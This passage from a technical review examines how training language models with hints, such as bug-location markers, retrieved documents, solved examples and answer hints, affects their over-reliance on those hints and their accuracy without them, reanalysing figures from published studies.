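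The markers raised CodeT5's share of exact fixes from 25% to 48% on a test set of short Java functions, and from 16% to 42% on longer functions. A third format, CR3, kept the markers in the input but asked only for the replacement code, and it did about as well as CR2. Most of the gain therefore came from the location, not from having less to write. When the location is always correct, training will push a model to use it because it is so useful.

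Huang and colleagues also believed that fine-tuning had made the models forget. They found 48 Defects4J bugs whose code overlapped with the pre-training data in CodeSearchNet, and the tuned models reproduced the known fix for only three. But the researchers did not check how many of the 48 fixes the untuned models could reproduce, so the models may never have memorised them.

An extended version of the study, *Comprehensive Fine-Tuning Large Language Models of Code for Automated Program Repair* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has much better evidence. It revisits the results of the 2023 experiment and reports 25 HumanEval-Java bugs that CodeGen-6B could fix before tuning but not afterwards.

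That is a large number for a model whose total score rose. The untuned model had fixed 46 HumanEval-Java bugs with the buggy line hidden, according to the 2023 figures that Macháček and colleagues reproduce, and the tuned model fixed 52. If the 25 lost bugs come from those 46, the tuned model kept 21 and gained 31:

| CodeGen-6B on HumanEval-Java | Tuned model fixes it | Tuned model fails | Total |
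|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model fixes it | 21 | 25 | 46 |
| Untuned model fails | 31 | not needed here | |
| Total | 52 | | |

The model would then have lost the ability to fix more than half of the bugs it could originally fix, even though it fixed six more overall. SORT_NUMBERS was therefore far from an isolated case, at least for CodeGen-6B.

Random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. The 2023 experiment used beam search, which builds the ten most probable outputs without random draws, so the same model should produce the same patches each time. However, a small change in the model can move a correct patch from tenth place to eleventh, and the patch then counts as lost.

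Huang and colleagues call these 25 losses catastrophic forgetting, but the count alone isn't enough to establish that. The tuned model was given the buggy line and a new prompt format, so over-reliance on that line or the change in format could explain some of the losses.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The damage from full fine-tuning in Macháček and colleagues' study raises the question of whether LoRA generally protects earlier abilities. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on InCoder-6B and StarCoder2-15B, using training sets of up to 100,000 pairs. The scores are correct repairs on HumanEval-Java:

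| Training pairs | InCoder-6B, LoRA | InCoder-6B, full | StarCoder2-15B, LoRA | StarCoder2-15B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 73 | 69 | 125 | 77 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 59 | 129 | 104 |
| 30,000 | 69 | 49 | 126 | 102 |
| 100,000 | 81 | 55 | 129 | 98 |

InCoder got worse with full fine-tuning as the training set grew from 10,000 to 30,000 pairs and never recovered, but with LoRA it ended up better than it started. Both methods used the same training data, so the presence of a hint can't by itself explain the difference.

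Huang and colleagues counted the bugs that a model fixed at all 11 training-set sizes they tried. For InCoder, the count was 51 with LoRA and 22 with full fine-tuning. For StarCoder2, it was 84 and 54. They conclude that LoRA causes less forgetting.

The raw counts exaggerate the difference because LoRA fixed more bugs overall. The number of bugs a model fixes at every size can't exceed the number it fixes at its worst size. InCoder's worst scores were 62 with LoRA and 49 with full fine-tuning, so the bugs it fixed at every size were 82% and 45% of the possible maximum. StarCoder2's worst scores were 103 and 68, and the corresponding figures are 82% and 79%. LoRA made InCoder's repairs much more stable than full fine-tuning did, but it made little difference for StarCoder2. These counts compare tuned models with one another, so they don't show how many of the bugs fixed by the untuned model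 could still be fixed after tuning.

Silva and colleagues' results also depend on the model. They fully fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B and DeepSeekCoder-6.7B with the faulty code shown, and compared them with LoRA versions:

| Model | Method | Defects4J | HumanEval-Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Untuned | 83 | 103 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Full fine-tuning | 98 | 100 |
| CodeLlama-7B | LoRA | 144 | 109 |
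| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | Untuned | 104 | 110 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | Full fine-tuning | 138 | 119 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | LoRA | 128 | 124 |

Full fine-tuning raised CodeLlama's score from 91 to 100 when the prompt included the faulty code both before and after tuning. The apparent fall from 103 to 100 comes from comparing different prompts, the same flaw as in the 2023 comparison. The prompt omitted the faulty code for the untuned model's 103 but included it for the tuned model's 100.

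DeepSeekCoder improved on both benchmarks with either method, and full fine-tuning gave the better result on Defects4J. Updating every parameter therefore does not always cause large losses. The smaller DeepSeekCoder in Macháček and colleagues' study did much worse, but its training data and prompt were also different.

### Faulty code misleads untuned models too

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that faulty code can mislead a model even without fine-tuning. Each model received a description of a Python function and the first part of its code, and had to write the rest. The faulty version had one operator reversed, such as a plus changed to a minus.

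CodeGen-2B produced a working program 54.9% of the time after correct code but only 3.1% of the time after faulty code. Given only the description and the function's header, it succeeded 9.3% of the time, so it did worse with faulty code than with no code. The other three models showed the same pattern. InCoder-6B, for example, succeeded 50.6% of the time after correct code, 1.0% after faulty code and 6.9% with no code.

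This was a harder test than program repair because the models could not change the faulty code, so some of the failures may have been unavoidable. But Dinh and colleagues note that it is often possible to complete a working program from a faulty beginning, for instance by writing later code that makes up for the mistake.

Models can also reproduce a bug they have not been shown. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) gave untuned models only the code that came before a known one-line bug. The models wrote the buggy line far more often than the corrected one, especially when the buggy version had appeared in their training data. So when a model shown a buggy line writes it again, it may be copying the hint, or it may be writing the line it would most likely have produced anyway. Telling these apart requires a run with the line hidden.

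### When the marked location may be wrong

The studies so far all used correct bug locations, except in the IR1 and CR1 formats, which gave no location. Real repair tools have to estimate the location, and their estimates are sometimes wrong. In *A Deep Dive into Large Language Models for Automated Bug Localization*, Hossain, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built a system in which one model predicts the faulty tokens and a second, fine-tuned model replaces them.

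Hossain and colleagues compared several ways of presenting the code to the second model. One prompt worked best when the predicted locations were highly accurate, but with less accurate predictions, the best prompt varied with the dataset and the model. A format that works best with correct hints may therefore be a poor choice when hints are unreliable. But they were comparing prompts, so this result doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the models more vulnerable to wrong locations.

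Their system also shows why a false location is hard to use as a test of over-reliance. If a model can replace only the marked code and the bug is elsewhere, it usually can't repair the program, however well it understands the problem. A fair test has to let the model change other parts of the program, as in CR2, where the model writes the whole function.

In *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to insert bugs into correct programs. When the models wrote out whole programs, many of the outputs were identical to the input. They did better when they wrote only a list of changes. In a test with false bug locations, an unchanged program could be mistaken for evidence that the model relied on the false mark and found nothing to fix there. Runs with correct marks and with no marks would show how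 often models return the program unchanged even without a false mark.

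## Fine-tuning on prompts that contain documents or solved examples

Question answering is a fairer test of over-reliance than bug repair, because a model can ignore a useless document and answer from memory, while a false bug location can make a repair impossible. Researchers have also run the experiment on question answering that the repair studies lacked, in which they trained models on prompts with a hint that was always good and then gave the same models a bad one.

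Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled experiment in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. When the document in the prompt was useless, their fine-tuned models did much worse than the base models on two of five datasets. Mixing useless documents into the training data removed this loss. Results for prompts with solved examples are less consistent, because they depend on how closely the training examples resemble the problem to be solved.

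### Documents that always hold the answer

Many question-answering systems search a collection of documents and put the results into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search often returns a document that is on the right subject but does not contain the answer. Shen and colleagues call such a document *distracting*, and one that contains the answer *gold*.

They tested five open models that already followed instructions: Vicuna with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, and Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion. The questions came from five datasets:

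- **AmbigQA:** general-knowledge questions that Wikipedia can answer.
- **SciQ:** science questions, such as the name for a change that releases heat.
- **ePQA:** questions about products on Amazon, most of them with a yes-or-no answer.
- **MuSiQue:** *multi-hop* questions, which need facts from at least two passages. To name the father of the White Rabbit's creator, a model has to connect the rabbit to Lewis Carroll and Carroll to his father.
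- **TopiOCQA:** questions that continue a conversation. "Which club is associated with it" makes sense only after the earlier turns about guinea pigs.

Each dataset supplied about 3,000 training questions and 200 test questions. Shen and colleagues picked each distracting document from the top ten search results for a question, choosing the one that shared the fewest words with the answer, so the distracting documents resemble a real search engine's mistakes.

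The prompt included a warning that the context might not help and the instruction "When the context is unhelpful, answer it with your own knowledge." Shen and colleagues used this prompt before, during and after fine-tuning, which avoided the change of format that complicated the 2023 repair experiment. They scored each answer by recall, the percentage of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer.

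The table gives averages over the five models, with full fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Base model, distracting document | Tuned on gold documents, distracting document | Tuned without documents, no document |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 36.0 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| SciQ | 43.2 | 30.5 | 59.3 |
| MuSiQue | 8.9 | 5.6 | 19.0 |
| ePQA | 43.7 | 42.2 | 53.2 |
| TopiOCQA | 23.1 | 22.8 | 45.0 |

The first two columns compare each fine-tuned model with its base model, given the same prompt and documents. All five models scored lower after fine-tuning, by 11 to 33 points on AmbigQA and by 8 to 17 points on SciQ. The largest drop was Vicuna-33B's on AmbigQA, from 53.3 to 20.2.

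On the other three datasets the average loss was small, and some models improved slightly. Shen and colleagues suggest that the base models were already close to guessing on these questions when the document was distracting, so their scores could not fall much further. This is plausible for MuSiQue, where the base models scored 8.9, and for ePQA, where guessing yes or no earns a fair score.

Whether tuning helps overall depends on how often the search engine finds the answer. On AmbigQA, tuning raised the average by only 4 points with gold documents, from 71.6 to 75.6, but lowered it by almost 21 points with distracting ones. The tuned models would therefore score higher overall only if the search found the answer at least about 84% of the time. On SciQ, the gain with gold documents was larger, from 67.7 to 81.2, and the break-even point is about 49%.

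The last column of the table comes from separate models that were trained and tested without documents. Shen and colleagues treat these scores as the upper limit for a model that can completely ignore a useless document. The gold-tuned models scored 11 to 30 points lower, but this compares two sets of tuned models that were also given different inputs. Part of the gap on TopiOCQA arose because tuning without documents raised the other models' average from 31.9 to 45.0, probably by teaching them how the conversations were laid out.

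Shen and colleagues did not test the gold-tuned models without a document, so their results can't fully separate the effect of following the document from the effect of weakened memory. Weakened memory seems the less likely cause, because the training was a single pass over about 3,000 examples, and the same amount of training without documents made the models slightly better at answering AmbigQA and SciQ questions from memory.

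Shen and colleagues also conclude that LoRA protects models against distracting documents better than full fine-tuning does. On AmbigQA, the average score was 25.2 with LoRA and 15.2 with full fine-tuning, but two models account for the whole advantage. Vicuna-33B scored 53.25 with distracting documents both before and after LoRA training, and Llama 2-13B went from 41.2 to 40.5. Neither improved with gold documents, so LoRA had probably hardly changed them. The other three models did change, and their scores with distracting documents fell to between 8 and 14, no better than after full fine-tuning.

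### Mixing in documents that do not help

Shen and colleagues then replaced 20% or 50% of the gold documents in the training data with distracting ones. The desired answer stayed the same, so in those examples the model could produce it only from memory. The scores below are again averages for full fine-tuning, and all but the last column are for tests with distracting documents:

| Dataset | Gold only | 20% distracting | 50% distracting | Tuned and tested without documents |
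|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 15.2 | 38.2 | 41.6 | 45.6 |
| SciQ | 30.5 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 59.3 |
| ePQA | 42.2 | 49.5 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| MuSiQue | 5.6 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| TopiOCQA | 22.8 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 45.0 |

On prompts with distracting documents, even the 20% mixture raised every average above the base model's score. When half the training documents were distracting, scores on gold documents stayed within about a point of the gold-only models' scores on four datasets and were almost 3 points higher on MuSiQue.

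The exceptions were MuSiQue, which has multi-hop questions, and TopiOCQA, which has conversational ones. On both, the models tuned on the 50% mixture remained 6 to 7 points below those tuned without documents, and on MuSiQue that gap is about a third of the possible score. Shen and colleagues suspect that longer inputs need more training data, since a MuSiQue prompt holds several passages and a TopiOCQA question includes a whole conversation.

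Earlier in the same year, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, had already trained Llama 2-7B on a mixture of prompts, some with a gold document and several distracting ones, and others with only distracting ones. The best share of prompts with a gold document was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset. Training on gold documents without distracting ones often gave worse results.

These comparisons are between tuned models. Zhang and colleagues also tested the base model, but it scored below 1% on one of their main datasets, with or without documents, largely because it did not phrase its answers in the expected style. Its score is therefore weak evidence of what it knew.

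Later comparisons between tuned models support the same conclusion. In *RAGShaper* (2026), an agent (a model that runs its own searches in several steps) averaged 48.8% exactly correct answers after training with distracting material and 33.8% after training on clean examples only. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, found that Qwen3 models trained with more relevant documents did worse when the documents were missing or misleading.

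In *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, Liu, Lin and Liu (2026) report that ordinary fine-tuning often fails to teach a model to use the relevant parts of its documents and ignore the rest. They attribute this to the structure of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from other parts of its input. Their finding is compatible with the more optimistic results above, because most prompts in Shen and colleagues' tests held a single document, either good or useless, and mixing worked less well on MuSiQue, where the model had to handle several passages at once.

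### Newer models and harder distractions

Base models are easily distracted too, so a tuned model's failure with a bad document does not by itself show that tuning caused the failure. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 24% of questions correctly without documents and about 17% with them. Telling a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, that it could ignore the documents hardly helped. It scored 19.5% without documents, 12.0% when told to answer from them, and 12.5% when told to use them only if they helped.

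*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) gives an example with Falcon-3-3B, also without task tuning. The prompt asks which film has the song "On the Road Again" and includes two passages. One gives the right answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the other says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

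To find passages like this, Amiraz and colleagues show a model one irrelevant passage p with a question q, and tell it to decline if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect of the passage is the probability that the model answers anyway:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(model declines | q, p)

A passage with a score of 0.9 draws an answer from the model nine times in ten, although it contains none.

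They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions, with five passages for each. One training set used the top five results of an ordinary search. The "hard" set used the most distracting passages they could find or generate, and half of its prompts contained no relevant passage at all. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test prompts without a relevant passage:

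| Test set | 3B, untuned | 3B, ordinary search | 3B, hard | 8B, untuned | 8B, ordinary search | 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 15.2 | 13.3 | 21.4 | 12.8 | 21.0 | 32.0 |
| PopQA | 8.4 | 8.8 | 14.9 | 8.7 | 16.6 | 21.6 |
| TriviaQA | 38.0 | 36.9 | 54.1 | 39.8 | 56.8 | 68.9 |
| WebQA | 21.4 | 20.7 | 35.0 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 36.8 |

After training on ordinary search results, the 3B model scored slightly below its untuned version on three of the four test sets. Training on a third set, drawn from a search with an extra ranking step, lowered its scores further, to 11.5 on Natural Questions and 33.3 on TriviaQA. These losses against the base model were much smaller than those on AmbigQA in 2024. The 8B model improved on every test set.

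Ordinary search results sometimes lack the answer, so this training already contained some of the mixing that Shen and colleagues had to add, which may be why it did so little harm. Training on the hard set improved both models in every test where the answer was missing, but made the 8B model slightly worse when the answer was present. On Natural Questions prompts with a relevant passage, the 8B model scored 59.8 after hard training and 62.4 after ordinary training.

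### Three ways to choose solved examples

A base model can often pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Ordinary fine-tuning, on inputs without examples, often weakens this ability and can leave the model making little use of the information in its prompt. One remedy is to include solved examples in the training prompts, so that the model learns the task in its weights and is also trained to use examples.

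The examples serve as hints, and their value varies. A solved problem almost identical to the new one nearly gives the answer away, while an unrelated one shows little more than the format. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, tested how the choice of training examples affects the tuned model, and compared three methods:

- **Random:** draw the examples at random from the training data.
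- **Similar:** use the examples whose inputs most resemble the new input, according to a keyword search.
- **Contrastive:** draw all the examples at random in half of the training prompts, use the most similar ones in a quarter, and in the last quarter combine one example, chosen with a preference for similar inputs, with random ones. In about a tenth of the fully random and fully similar prompts, replace one example with a paraphrase of the new input and its correct answer.

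They fine-tuned four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters to translate from English into German, Hindi, Lithuanian and Tamil. Each language had a general test set and a specialised one, such as texts about medicines, which makes 32 combinations of model, language and test set. They also tested the methods on turning questions into database queries (text-to-SQL) and on turning requests in Spanish, German and French into a formal notation (semantic parsing). They trained all the translation models with LoRA on 50,000 sentence pairs. Each training prompt contained between zero and five examples, and each test prompt contained five.

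The test prompts varied in how useful their examples were. Some contained only random examples, some contained the five most similar to the test sentence, some mixed one similar example with random ones, and some included a paraphrase of the test sentence with its correct translation. Malu and colleagues then grouped the results by how closely the best example in each prompt matched the test sentence.

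Models trained on random examples translated about equally well no matter how close the best example was. When the prompt contained a very close match, they did worse than models trained without examples, which in turn did worse than the untuned base models. The loss relative to the base models reflects under-reliance on hints, since the models failed to use an example that nearly contained the answer. When training examples are seldom related to the problem, using them does little to improve a model's answers.

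Models trained on similar examples made good use of close matches. When no example was close, they translated worse than all the other tuned models. Malu and colleagues describe this weakness only relative to other tuned models, so the result does not show that the training made the models worse than they were before.

The weakness also depends on the data. It appeared in semantic parsing but not in text-to-SQL, where the pool of examples was so small that the "most similar" ones were often hardly related to the question, making many of those prompts effectively random. On a synthetic puzzle with only 200 training examples, when no close match was available, the models trained on similar examples even did best.

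### Scores for memory, use of examples and copying

A model might score poorly on translation because it hasn't learned the task or because an unrelated example distracted it. Malu and colleagues tracked three scores during training to distinguish between these causes.

Let x\* be the new input and y\* its correct output. The prompt contains a set C of k solved examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ). The model's output is ŷ_C with the examples and ŷ_∅ without them. K measures how similar two inputs are, sim measures how similar two outputs are, and E is the average over many prompts.

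**The in-weights score** uses random examples:

E[ sim(ŷ_C, ŷ_∅) ]

It is high if adding random examples changes the output little, as should happen with a model that solves the task from its weights.

**The in-context score** uses prompts in which one example is a paraphrase of x\* with the correct output y\*, and the rest are random:

E[ Σⱼ K(x\*, xⱼ) · sim(ŷ_C, yⱼ) / Σⱼ K(x\*, xⱼ) ]

The score is a weighted average of how similar the output is to each answer in the prompt, with the most weight on the closest examples. Suppose the paraphrase has an input similarity of 0.8 and two random examples have 0.1 each. If the output's similarity to their answers is 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the score is 0.72 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.78. If its similarity to the paraphrase's answer drops to 0.5, the score drops to 0.46.

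**The blind-copy score** starts from the same kind of prompt but shuffles the answers so that none stays with its own input. With i\* as the position of the paraphrase, the score is:

E[ max over i ≠ i\* of sim(ŷ_C, yᵢ) ]

Malu and colleagues illustrate the shuffle with three examples:

| Input in the prompt | Its own answer | Answer after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, unrelated to x\* | y₁ | y\* |
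| x₂, a paraphrase of x\* | y\* | y₃ |
| x₃, unrelated to x\* | y₃ | y₁ |

A model that chooses an example by its similarity to x\* will pick the paraphrase and output y₃. This translation is wrong, but it is the right response if the model relies only on its examples. The copy score compares the output with the other two answers, y\* and y₁, and takes the closer match, so an output of y₃ scores low. An output of y₁ scores high because the model has copied an answer attached to an unrelated sentence.

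An output of y\* also gets a high copy score, whether the model copied y\* from the first example or ignored the examples and translated x\* correctly, so a high score does not always indicate copying. This flaw does not seem to explain the results, however, because it would raise the scores of the models that rely most on their weights, and those models had falling copy scores.

With random examples, the in-weights score rose during training while the in-context score steadily dropped, which fits the flat translation results. With similar examples, the in-context score held steady or rose, but the in-weights score was clearly lower than with the other methods and the copy score was higher. Malu and colleagues acknowledge that the low in-weights score has two possible explanations. The model may have learned less of the task, or unrelated examples may have distracted it from what it had learned.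 Accuracy on prompts with no examples would help decide between these explanations, but the translation tests always included five examples.

Malu and colleagues also caution that the copy test is artificial, because shuffled answers don't appear in training or normal use. They therefore treat the score as a stress test, not an estimate of how often a model would copy in practice.

They do show two cases of copying with ordinary random examples. A model trained on similar examples was asked to translate "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" into Lithuanian. It gave the Lithuanian for "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose", copied word for word from its prompt. Another was asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report into Tamil, but returned the Tamil for a sentence about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison. The two sentences shared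 only the word "Iraq". The models trained on contrastive examples attempted a real translation both times, though the Tamil one mistranslated the study group as journalists.

The base models' answers to these two prompts are not given, so the copying may have been there before tuning. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *From Copying to Composition* that this is a real possibility. Their prompts define endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. An example then gives "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model has to name many big wugs. The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", but copying the ending of the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". Six of the 17 released models they tested strongly preferred the copied answer, including one with 12 billion parameters.

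### How contrastive examples reduce both faults

Contrastive selection works by making the usefulness of the examples unpredictable. Half of the prompts contain random examples, and copying these seldom gives the right output, so the model has to learn the task itself. The similar examples and paraphrases teach it to use a close match when there is one. When a prompt combines one similar example with several random ones, the model also has to pick out the similar one, since copying any other would usually be wrong.

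The contrastive models were among the best at high similarity and competitive at low similarity. Their in-weights score rose almost as much as with random examples, their in-context score held up, and their copy score fell. These comparisons are with other tuned models, except in the high-similarity translation tests. There the comparison is with the base models, which had scored higher than models tuned in the ordinary way or with random examples.

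Malu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Removing the paraphrases lowered results when the prompt contained a very close match, and removing the naturally similar examples lowered them at medium similarity. But when neither method used paraphrases, a plain mixture of prompts with only random examples and prompts with only similar ones did as well as the contrastive method, so combining both kinds of example in one prompt made no measurable difference in that test. Malu and colleagues still expect the combined prompts to help in other settings, because a model trained on the plain mixture could learn to switch between ignoring all the examples and copying any of them.

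In their most telling variation, they added a paraphrase of every training sentence to the example pool and always chose the most similar examples. Every training prompt then contained something close to the answer, much as every prompt in the 2023 repair experiment contained the buggy line. The models did well when the test prompt contained a close match, but far worse than the contrastive models when it did not. The paraphrases did not cause this problem when only a small share of the prompts contained them, so the damage came from the hint always being present. Shen and colleagues' gold documents were also always present, and in both cases training on some prompts where the hint didn't help fixed the problem.

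The remedy may worsen performance on other tasks, which Malu and colleagues did not test. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses a simplified model that learns a linear rule with d input variables from examples in its prompt. Before fine-tuning, given unlimited examples, the model predicts as well as the noise in the data allows. After fine-tuning of all its attention parameters on one rule, with no examples in the prompt, it predicts no better when given examples than a model that always predicts zero.

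Updating only the value matrix, one part of the attention mechanism, limits the damage to 1/(d + 4)² of that error, or 1% when d is 6. Adding training prompts with solved examples removes the remaining error on the rule used for fine-tuning, but raises the error on the opposite rule to 4/(d + 4)², or 4% when d is 6. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on real data, training with examples from one task likewise mainly improved in-context learning on that task and weakened it on others.

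## Answer hints in training for reasoning tasks

A solved example gives the answer to a similar problem, but some training prompts include the answer, or a whole solution, to the problem the model has to solve. Training on these prompts can make a model use hints far more while its accuracy without them hardly changes. The worst failures without hints came when every training prompt included the answer.

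### A programming tutor trained with the solutions in view

In *MUSE*, Cen and Sonkar (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B to tutor students on programming problems. Each problem had three valid solutions: a slow brute-force method, a better one and the most efficient one. The tutor was supposed to help students finish the solution they had chosen, then point them to a more efficient one.

Cen and Sonkar used supervised fine-tuning on about 640 artificial conversations to make three versions of the tutor. One never had the list of solutions in its prompt, one had it during training but not during testing, and one had it both times. Another language model then judged how each tutor replied to a finished solution. A reply scored 1 if it guided the student towards a more efficient solution, −1 if it guided the student towards a less efficient one, and 0 otherwise. The table gives average scores, depending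 on whether the student had explained the chosen approach correctly:

| Version | List in training | List in testing | Correct explanation | Faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | No | 0.343 | 0.349 |
| Tuned | No | No | 0.570 | 0.625 |
| Tuned | Yes | No | 0.573 | 0.498 |
| Tuned | Yes | Yes | 0.936 | 0.903 |

The tutor tested without its list of solutions scored far below the one tested with it, but still beat the base model. So training with the solutions visible did not, on average, make the tutor worse than the base model.

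The tutor trained with the list may have learned slightly less than the one trained without it. Their scores were almost the same when the student's explanation was correct, but differed by 0.127 when it was faulty. Cen and Sonkar tested on 30 problems in each of three random splits of the data, so this difference amounts to about 11 of 90 replies and may be due to chance. They also measured how often the tutor supported the student's own approach or gave advice that fitted any approach. On this measure, the tutor trained with the list did worse with correct explanations (0.518 against 0.606) and slightly better with faulty ones (0.614 against 0.596).

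Cen and Sonkar did not give the list to the base model. A list of better solutions would help almost any tutor suggest one, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 0.936 depended on training with the list. They suggest that fine-tuning taught the tutor to move on to a better solution and that the list identified that solution. If so, the tutor whose list was removed lacked information rather than relying too much on a hint.

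### More use of hints, almost the same accuracy without them

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained models to use hints so they could study how to detect hint use. In the hint, the user suggests the right answer, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and asks for the model's opinion.

Ferreira and colleagues began with small Llama models already trained on either school mathematics or common-sense questions. Some models answered directly, some wrote out their reasoning first, and others, called CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in internal states that a reader can't see. The researchers then fine-tuned all of them further on a mixture in which only some prompts contained the hint.

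Because agreement with a hint doesn't prove that the model used it, Ferreira and colleagues measure the *total effect*:

total effect = (how often the answer matches the hint when the hint is present) − (how often it matches when the hint is absent)

Their hints were always correct, so the total effect is simply the accuracy with the hint minus the accuracy without it. The table gives percentages before and after the hint training:

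| Task and model | No hint, before | No hint, after | Hint, before | Hint, after | Total effect, before | Total effect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, direct answer | 25.5 | 25.3 | 47.5 | 99.6 | 22.0 | 74.3 |
| Maths, written reasoning | 61.9 | 59.5 | 58.7 | 98.6 | −3.2 | 39.1 |
| Maths, CODI | 55.5 | 54.4 | 30.7 | 94.5 | −24.8 | 40.1 |
| Maths, SIM-CoT | 56.1 | 54.5 | 29.5 | 93.4 | −26.6 | 38.9 |
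| Common sense, direct answer | 68.3 | 68.3 | 75.0 | 97.0 | 6.7 | 28.7 |
| Common sense, written reasoning | 62.9 | 63.2 | 86.4 | 95.5 | 23.5 | 32.3 |
| Common sense, CODI | 66.4 | 65.8 | 67.4 | 96.3 | 1.0 | 30.5 |
| Common sense, SIM-CoT | 64.4 | 63.4 | 66.4 | 98.8 | 2.0 | 35.4 |

Hint use rose in every case. The largest drop in accuracy without the hint was 2.4 points, for written reasoning in mathematics. This is three times the variation between repeated training runs, so it is probably a small but real loss.

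The negative total effects seem odd because they occurred even with correct hints. Before the hint training, a correct hint cut CODI's accuracy in mathematics from 55.5% to 30.7%. The extra number probably confused the model, which had likely never seen such a sentence in its mathematics training. Its accuracy without the hint shows that it still had the skill, but it used that skill less reliably when the prompt was unfamiliar.

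Ferreira and colleagues kept prompts without hints in the mixture to preserve accuracy, so the small losses don't show what would happen if every prompt had a hint. They also didn't test the tuned models with wrong hints. In training, a model could do well by copying the hint whenever there was one and solving the problem otherwise. Such a model would keep its ability to solve problems without hints, but it would also follow wrong hints unless its training included unhelpful ones, like the distracting documents that Shen and colleagues mixed in.

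### How much success carries over when the hint is removed

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at each problem instead of learning to reproduce a given output. A checker rewards the correct attempts, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce, so researchers sometimes add a hint to get a few successes. Reinforcement learning may also differ from training on given outputs in how much it makes a model forget.

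These successes are useful only if they teach the model something that works without the hint. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare two hints for a problem with a quadratic expression. One suggests factoring the left-hand side, which the model might have thought of anyway. The other does the important step for the model by stating that x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3).

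Their measure of this difference is *hint reliance*. Let q be the problem, h the hint, and τ one complete written attempt. The model assigns τ a probability π(τ | q) without the hint and π(τ | q + h) with it. The reliance of that attempt is:

log π(τ | q + h) − log π(τ | q)

It is zero if the model was equally likely to write the attempt without the hint, and large if the attempt depended on the hint. Let ρ be the average reliance of the correct attempts that the model writes with the hint. If p_h is the chance of success with the hint and p the chance without it, then:

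p ≥ p_h × exp(−ρ)

If a model succeeds 80% of the time with a hint and has an average reliance of 1, its chance of success without the hint is at least 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.29.

The bound holds because reliance has two parts:

ρ = log(p_h / p) + D

The logarithm measures how much the hint raises the chance of success. D, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the hint changes which correct solutions the model tends to write. D is never negative, so log(p_h / p) can't exceed ρ, and rearranging this gives the bound. If the model in the example succeeded 40% of the time without the hint, the logarithm would be log 2, or 0.69, and D would be the remaining 0.31. If D were zero, the chance of success without the hint would equal the minimum of 0.29.

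High hint reliance doesn't prove that a model would fail without the hint, because the hint may have led it to an unusual solution when it could have found a common one by itself. Hint reliance also isn't the same as over-reliance, since the measure covers only attempts that reached the right answer.

The guarantee quickly becomes too weak to be useful as attempts get longer. If an attempt has 1,000 tokens and the hint adds 0.01 to the log-probability of each, the reliance is 10. With 80% success under the hint, the guaranteed minimum would be about 0.00004. Xia and colleagues therefore divide the reliance by the length of the attempt. This lets them compare hints, but the result can no longer be used in the bound. The bound also describes a model at one moment and doesn't predict how the next training step will change it.

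They used the measure to train a second model to write hints for problems on which all eight attempts had failed. The hint-writer earned a reward when its hint led to a mixture of successes and failures, and in the full method it earned less if reliance was high. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics tests, always without hints:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.8 | 37.8 |
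| Reinforcement learning without hints | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| With hints, no penalty for reliance | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| With hints and a penalty for reliance | 24.6 | 44.2 |

Without the penalty, the models' reliance on hints rose steadily during training. This limited their improvement, but they still did better without hints than they had before training. One likely reason is that only problems with no successful attempts got hints, so the models still got plenty of practice without them.

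The penalty made the hints shorter and less specific, and sometimes less effective at first. For one geometry problem, the hint written with the penalty was 18 words long and suggested a general approach, and 13% of attempts succeeded. Without the penalty, the hint was 108 words long and set up the equations, and 38% of attempts succeeded.

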